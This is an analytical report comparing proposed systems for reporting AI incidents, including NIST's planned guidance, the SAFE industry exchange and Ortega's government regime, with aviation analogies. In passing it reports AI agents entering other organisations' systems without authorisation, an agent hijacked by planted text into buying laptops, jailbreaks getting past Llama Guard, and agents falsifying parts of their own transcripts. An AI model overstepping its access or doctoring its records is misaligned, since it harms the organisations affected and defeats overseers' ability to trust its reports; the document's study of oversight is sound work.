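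NIST plans to revise SP 800-61, its general guide to incident response, to account for AI. It is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. NIST made the same distinction in its opening talk at the workshop, where its examples of malfunction included invented facts, models that encourage users' delusions, and failures in critical infrastructure. The work on misuse and malfunction was to concentrate on harm to national security and public safety, so it might offer little guidance on a case involving $60,000 worth of laptops.

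Under this plan, the purchase with planted text would probably belong in Part A, and the purchase without it in Part B. NIST described AI systems as "both targets and sources of risk" in its invitation to the workshop, and a hijacked purchasing agent is both. Investigators need a shared set of first steps, because until they know the cause they will have to guess which part to follow. Separate guidance would still be useful after that.

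MeriTalk reports that NIST has set no deadlines for this work, which also includes forming a group to exchange lessons from incidents. Congress may create another source of such lessons. In September, Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill for a five-member board that would investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging AI risks but have no regulatory power, according to ExecutiveGov. The board might be able to settle disputes over the cause of a serious incident, but it would be unlikely to investigate a minor one, such as an unwanted order of laptops.

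### Laboratories, victims and identity logs

A Mitiga co-founder argues in TechRadar that the October practices are written for the wrong people. He counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations was training or evaluating an agent at the time. He also objects that the definition leaves out prompt injection, which threatens any company that uses agents.

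His most specific complaint is that the practices leave identity records out of the evidence to be monitored. These records show which account logged in, what permissions it had and which access tokens it used. The practices list four layers to monitor: the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network. In the laptop case, the supplier's login records could show that the agent's account placed the order, even if the agent's own log was incomplete. Identity also matters for the clean-up. Under the practices, a laboratory should revoke the credentials it controls, so the affected organisation has to find and cancel any others itself.

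The agencies' stated scope addresses part of this criticism. CISA said the guidance was particularly for "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards" and other high-risk systems that are not public, according to The Vanguard USA. A laboratory testing such an agent can't monitor the login records of every company the agent might reach. The agencies also ask laboratories to notify victims, share transcripts with them and set up channels to receive their reports. They refer readers to a separate CISA and NIST report on protecting identity tokens, as ExecutiveGov notes.

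The NSA's press release weakens that answer, because it "strongly" encouraged all organisations using SI to adopt the practices. A hospital that took this advice would find instructions for preserving model weights, which it doesn't have, but little about its login records. The co-founder's company sells security services, so he has an interest in making the omission look serious. But the workshop participants also identified agents' accounts and permissions as an area that needs work, which suggests he is right about the gap.

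He advises companies to keep their own audit logs for longer than usual, to write notification terms into contracts with agent vendors, and to make sure that laboratories know how to contact them. Providing a contact takes little effort, but as Services Australia found, someone also has to read the messages promptly.

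## Two proposed designs: an industry exchange and a government regime

The October practices specify whom a laboratory should inform about an incident, but they are voluntary and make nobody responsible for warning other companies about one company's failure. Two proposals would do more, though neither appears to be in operation. Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that Nvidia launched after the attack on Hugging Face, drafted the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), through which companies would report incidents to one another in confidence. Earlier, in March 2025, a researcher proposed a US law that would require developers to report incidents to a government agency within 24 hours and let the agency order changes to their security.

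### What SAFE's members would have to do

The alliance began on 27 July 2026 with about two dozen members. It had more than 120 by 4 August, when the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, opened the SAFE draft for comment. The foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) credits the first version to contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members.

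SAFE would be open to developers, deployers, cloud hosts, tool suppliers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, so all four companies behind the insurer's claims assistant could join. Members would report certain near misses and three kinds of incident:

- An AI system enters or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation.
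- An AI system breaches confidential information.
- An AI system keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission.

Under the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A company would have to report an agent that broke into a real server even if the agent had treated the server as a simulation. A member could also report a leak before finding out whether hidden text had caused it, which avoids a problem with the US definition of a control incident. An attack like EchoLeak would presumably count. The agent that bought 40 laptops without permission might not, because it used a valid login and leaked nothing. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon would not count, nor would a campaign to copy a model.

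The deadlines below come from Axios and from Cybersecurity Dive, which also quotes some of the qualifications attached to them.

| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tell the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a first confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
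| 90 days | Provide an update on repairs |

The first of these improves on the European, Californian and New York reporting laws, none of which requires a developer to tell the victim. The 30-day deadline is weaker than it looks because it is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", and a company's lawyers can usually find one that justifies missing it.

Members would also have to preserve evidence. TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines*, a commentary from a company that makes web agents, counts nine categories of required evidence, including prompts, tool calls, permissions, human approvals and the identities under which agents acted. The identity records would fill a gap that the Mitiga co-founder found in the October practices. TinyFish also argues that such a list determines which incidents the institution recognizes. This is a fair warning, since a company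 that logged almost nothing would have little to report and might look safer than one that logged everything.

SAFE would study the reports for failures that recur across companies and use them to write tests, detection rules, recommended configurations and response guidance. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that ordinary vulnerability disclosure doesn't suit agents, because there is no patch to issue when a model uses access it shouldn't have. That is true of the model's behaviour, but the system it entered may still have an ordinary flaw, as the Medicare portal did, and the owner needs to hear about that quickly. Krell expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable, because an agent's failed attempt to cross a boundary never makes the news.

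The Linux Foundation says that no "broadly adopted" framework exists for sharing such failures in confidence, though there are narrower exchanges. MITRE, the non-profit behind the ATLAS catalogue of attacks, opened an AI incident-sharing scheme in October 2024. Organisations submit accounts of incidents, and a community of contributors receives anonymised versions. The Frontier Model Forum has its own exchange for large developers. SAFE would add fixed deadlines, a duty to keep evidence and a membership that includes banks and other users of AI.

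### Who has joined, and what they have joined

The Open Secure AI Alliance's own page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments in September, and no adopted version appears to have followed. Joining the alliance doesn't commit a company to SAFE's deadlines, so the membership of 120 shows interest in the alliance's work but is weak evidence of how many would report.

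Amazon, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral are members of the alliance. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported on 9 October that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were not. Asked about OpenAI, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said that hundreds of companies were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them, but he didn't say whether OpenAI was one of them. OpenAI and Google had signed the open letter that led to the alliance, so they may object to something in the later plans or prefer an organisation they control.

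There is some evidence for the latter. ETV Bharat (2026), relaying in Hindi a report by The Information, says that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan their own body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would start work by early 2027 and set practical standards for the three companies' public safety promises, which is a different job from collecting incident reports. The absence of OpenAI and Anthropic from SAFE is still a serious weakness, because their models carried out several of the agent breaches that SAFE is meant to learn from. Hugging Face could report what the intruding agents did, but only OpenAI had the agents' reasoning.

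### Incidents defined before they happen

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a US law. Alejandro Ortega works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. His paper addresses only the gravest threats, such as help with biological weapons, attacks on the electricity grid and loss of control over an AI system.

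A developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model, which is a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. Evidence would support narrow claims, which would in turn support broader ones. A developer might claim that its model can't help a technically able person with no security training to find and exploit software flaws. The evidence could be an experiment in which novices did no better with the model than without it. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in the case.

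The developer would decide in advance, while it has time to think, what counts as bad news. Ortega contrasts this with a definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental body, which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. If a developer discovers someone using its model to overwhelm a water plant's network, the engineer on duty may know nothing about water plants and so be unable to judge what is plausible. Checking the event against a written claim should be quicker.

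It also covers near misses, because a claim can turn out to be false before anyone is hurt. The nuclear industry works similarly. In 2024 an American plant told the regulator that its secondary containment, a barrier against radiation leaks, had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown.

Ortega admits that developers would have a reason to claim as little as possible, because every claim adds to what they may have to report. He suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This would close the loophole but lose some of the clarity that made the idea attractive, because judging whether an event weakens such a broad claim is about as hard as judging whether it could plausibly lead to harm. Ortega also leaves open how strong the evidence must be.

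Jailbreaks pose the opposite danger, that too many events would be reportable. In Ortega's example, the developer claims that its safeguards are robust against jailbreaks. One of Gray Swan's contests produced tens of thousands of successful attacks, any one of which would weaken such a claim. A numerical claim would probably work better. If a developer stated that no more than 2% of attacks succeed within 15 attempts, as Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 found, only evidence that the true rate was higher would be reportable.

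### From a phone call to an order

A developer would have to notify the agency as soon as it discovered an incident, and no more than 24 hours later. It could use an emergency telephone line or an inbox that, unlike Services Australia's mailbox for security flaws, is monitored day and night. The first report would briefly cover what happened, its effects and what the developer had done so far. Ortega took the deadline from other dangerous industries. Laboratories have 24 hours to tell the US National Institutes of Health that a genetically engineered organism has escaped containment, and nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to report an incident, depending on its severity.

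Ortega gives a hypothetical example. A developer finds that someone has used its model to write convincing fraudulent emails to employees of the electricity grid operator, and phones the agency six hours later. The agency warns the operator, checks that the attack hasn't succeeded and passes the attacker's details to the police. Twenty days after the first report, the agency begins a detailed investigation, for which it obtains the attacker's prompts, the model's answers and written reasoning, and enough access to the system to rerun the attack. It finds that a new jailbreak got past Llama Guard, the filter that Peng and colleagues tried to repair in their experiment.

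The agency then uses its power to order security changes. It requires this developer, and others that had overlooked fraudulent emails, to add this threat to their national security cases. It also writes a set of test inputs that would have gotten past the filter and orders developers to run them before releasing a model.

Orders like these could fix a recurring problem in the earlier cases, where each company repairs only its own product. But the agency's test inputs would be fixed, and developers would soon train their filters to pass them, as they have with published attack templates. An order to install one particular filter would be worse, since an attacker who beat it could use the same method against every developer. The agency would do better to require a level of resistance to adaptive attacks and let each developer decide how to reach it.

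*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) identifies seven features that distinguish reporting systems, including who sends and receives reports, how far a risk must have developed before it is reported, and what happens after a report. The table compares the two proposals on several of these features.

| | SAFE | Ortega's regime |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning across the industry | Countering threats to national security |
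| Who reports | Members of any kind that handle AI systems | Developers of frontier models on public release |
| Who receives reports | The exchange, with governments as observers | A government agency |
| What counts | Unauthorised access, leaks, continued probing and certain near misses | Any event that weakens a claim in the national security case |
| First report | Four business days | 24 hours |
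| Enforcement | Members' agreement | Law |
| What follows | Recommendations and shared tests | Containment, investigation and binding orders |

### The cases each design would catch

SAFE fits the summer's agent breaches well. OpenAI's agents entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, which SAFE covers even if the agents were being tested. In the Medicare case, OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August and took 30 days to tell Services Australia. A SAFE member in its position would have had to do so as soon as possible after the discovery.

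Ortega's regime would probably have missed both breaches, because it covers only publicly available models and the breaches happened during internal tests. He notes that developers could in principle write national security cases for internal use as well, an extension that looks essential after the events of 2026.

His design suits the GTG-1002 espionage campaign better. Attackers used prompts to get a released model to break into companies and government agencies, which would weaken almost any claim that its safeguards prevent such attacks. Under his design, Anthropic would have had a day to notify the agency. Anthropic worked with the authorities during its ten-day investigation anyway, so the deadline might have made less difference than it seems. But the agency would also have gained the right to see the evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public.

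Both designs have difficulty with openly released models, since neither helps when an attacker runs the model on a private computer. Ortega leaves these models aside but suggests that their hosts might do the reporting. SAFE is meant to apply equally to open and proprietary systems, and a host or deployer could join it.

### Counting the operators a late warning leaves exposed

Suppose an attack on office assistants reaches one new operator each day, and the first victim to notice it immediately works out what happened. If every other operator receives a usable warning one day later, about one more will have been exposed. With a six-day delay, about six more will have been exposed, and with a 30-day delay, about 30.

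These delays correspond to deadlines in the two proposals. Ortega's proposal has a one-day deadline. SAFE's deadline of four business days often means six calendar days because of the weekend. If OpenAI had been reporting the Medicare breach to SAFE, four business days from Tuesday 11 August would have ended on Monday 17 August. SAFE's deadline for a public report is thirty days.

In the Linux Foundation's description, SAFE would collect and analyse reports, notify affected organisations and develop recommendations. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) describes the same sequence. However, neither account includes an alert to all members when a report arrives. An operator that the attack hasn't reached yet might therefore hear nothing until the public report, a delay closer to 30 days than to six.

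The government regime has a similar gap. The 24-hour notice goes to the agency, which decides whether containment is necessary. In Ortega's example, the agency promptly warns the electricity grid, the target of the fraudulent emails, but doesn't warn other developers about the jailbreak. The investigation that identifies the jailbreak starts only on day 20, and other developers' filters might be vulnerable to it throughout. At best, other developers would receive a warning after one day, if the agency confirmed the report and sent out the warning immediately.

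Slow detection makes the differences less important. If the first victim took 54 days to notice, as OpenAI did with the Medicare access, the totals would be about 55, 60 and 84 operators. Each day saved in detection would help as much as a day saved in reporting, and more days could be saved in detection.

Faster-spreading attacks make the differences larger. If the number of exposed operators started at one and doubled every three days, it would reach four after six days and 1,024 after 30. Other attacks are over before any of these deadlines. The malicious LiteLLM packages were available for three hours at most, so a warning the next day couldn't have prevented any installations, but it could still have prompted companies to replace their passwords before attackers used them.

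An exchange could shorten the delay with little effort by sending members a few lines on the day it received a report. These would list whatever members could search for or block, and the explanation could follow later. Some alerts would prove false, and members who received too many false alerts would stop reading them. Marking how sure the sender is, as CISA does, would help members decide which alerts to act on first. SAFE's drafters asked for changes, so someone may well have suggested this.

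### What pilots get for reporting

The Linux Foundation compares SAFE to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that the NASA system was the model for SAFE. He also said that the software around an agent, which monitors everything the agent does, "is the flight recorder".

These remarks mix two separate arrangements. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics have sent NASA written reports of mistakes and hazards, such as a misheard instruction or a runway entered by accident. NASA removes the names, looks for patterns and alerts the aviation authorities to urgent dangers. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), not NASA, investigates crashes, and it has legal powers to examine wreckage, maintenance records and flight recorders. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can then change the rules for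 every airline, as it did after the attacks of September 2001 by requiring reinforced cockpit doors.

SAFE borrows confidential reporting from NASA's system and detailed evidence from the NTSB's, but it lacks the legal powers that let the NTSB obtain that evidence. Ortega's regime is modelled directly on the NTSB and the FAA, but it combines their roles in one agency. American aviation keeps the investigator separate from the regulator partly so that the investigator can criticise the regulator.

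TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* explains why pilots are willing to report. NASA, which can't punish them, holds the reports and removes their identities, and the FAA waives penalties for those who qualify. TinyFish calls the waiver "immunity", but it covers only inadvertent violations, generally requires a report within ten days, and doesn't apply to accidents or crimes. The FAA can still use other evidence to establish that a pilot broke a rule, but a pilot who then shows NASA's receipt for the report usually keeps their licence.

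SAFE has no equivalent. According to TinyFish, the draft provides that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", so a court could order a company to hand over the records it had preserved for the exchange. This is a practical concern now that California is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Existing US law protects the sharing of some technical details, such as a malicious web address, but probably not a developer's account of how its own controls failed. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. But Nvidia founded the alliance, and the developers with the most to lose hadn't joined.

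An industry exchange can't solve this alone, because only a body that can punish companies can offer them leniency. A government could promise lighter penalties for companies that report to SAFE on time, much as Australia plans to do for reports under its own law. Ortega's agency would have the power to punish, although he doesn't propose using it this way. Any protection should probably cover the written report and not the underlying logs. A patient whose medical file leaked may need those logs to prove a claim, and it would be unfair if a company could withhold them by sending a copy to an exchange.

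Even with legal protection, removing names from reports would protect AI companies less than it protects pilots. NASA has received more than a million reports, so a pilot is usually hard to identify once the name is removed. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. A report that a developer's test agents had attacked a host of AI models would have pointed to OpenAI even without the company's name.

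Pilots also share the danger because they are on the aircraft. But a developer whose agent enters a government website is harmed mainly by the publicity, which it can avoid by not disclosing the incident.

Pilots report to NASA's system as individuals, whereas SAFE's duties would fall on organisations, whose managers and lawyers would see a report before it was sent. A system closer to NASA's would have let an engineer on the OpenAI team that saw the warning signs in May report them confidentially to an outside body. This might have had more effect than another duty on the company, which could report only what its leaders understood.

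The software around an agent can serve as a flight recorder only if the agent can't write to the record. A real flight recorder is a sealed device that pilots can't edit, whereas OpenAI's agents falsified parts of some of their own transcripts.

### Staying out, and taking over

A company can avoid SAFE's duties by not joining, or by leaving when it has something embarrassing to report. SAFE could presumably expel a member that hid an incident, but it would then lose access to that member's evidence. Customer pressure might be more effective. BlackRock, Capital One and Visa belong to the alliance, and if large buyers wrote SAFE's deadlines into their contracts, developers would find those deadlines harder to refuse.

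A law would bind every developer it covered, but it would still depend on developers to find incidents. Ortega doesn't say how actively they should look, or whether an agency would have the technical skill to investigate. CISA's staff shortages suggest that Congress could give an agency legal powers without enough staff to use them. Rulemaking can also be slow. After a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975, the United States took until 1980 to issue new fire protection rules. AI developers now replace their leading models within months, so a rule that took five years would take effect after the system it was written for had been replaced.

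Either body could come to serve the companies it is meant to examine, which political scientists call capture. Nvidia founded the alliance and helped to draft SAFE. Open Source For You's *Nvidia Hands Over the Open Secure AI Alliance to the Linux Foundation* describes Hugging Face, another drafter, as now part of Nvidia. CrowdStrike and Cisco sell security products that SAFE's recommendations might favour. The alliance also promotes open models, while the best-known breaches came from companies that keep their leading models closed, so the alliance's analysts could be tempted to blame secrecy.

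Weatherford told Tech.eu that one of Nvidia's motives was the discussion of new AI laws in Washington, and that the company was "trying to get in front of this conversation". A voluntary exchange might persuade politicians to postpone a compulsory one, even if its most important potential members didn't join.

The draft addresses this risk by recommending independent governance, in which no vendor or part of the industry controls the findings and governments attend only as observers. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that the alliance moved to the foundation on 2 September to give it a neutral home. That is an improvement on Nvidia running it, but technology companies provide much of the Linux Foundation's money, and the move doesn't settle who would read the confidential reports. Analysts from a member company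 would learn about their competitors' worst failures, so SAFE needs its own staff, as NASA's system has.

A government agency would have no product to sell, but it would still depend on developers. Ortega expects them to help with investigations because they know their models best. The agency would also recruit from the same small group of specialists, and its employees might hope to return to better-paid jobs. Aviation shows the risk of this dependence. The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Publishing the agency's orders and the reasons for them, with dangerous details removed, would let outsiders see whether it was too lenient with developers. SAFE's 30-day public reports could do the same, provided companies didn't use the exceptions to avoid them.
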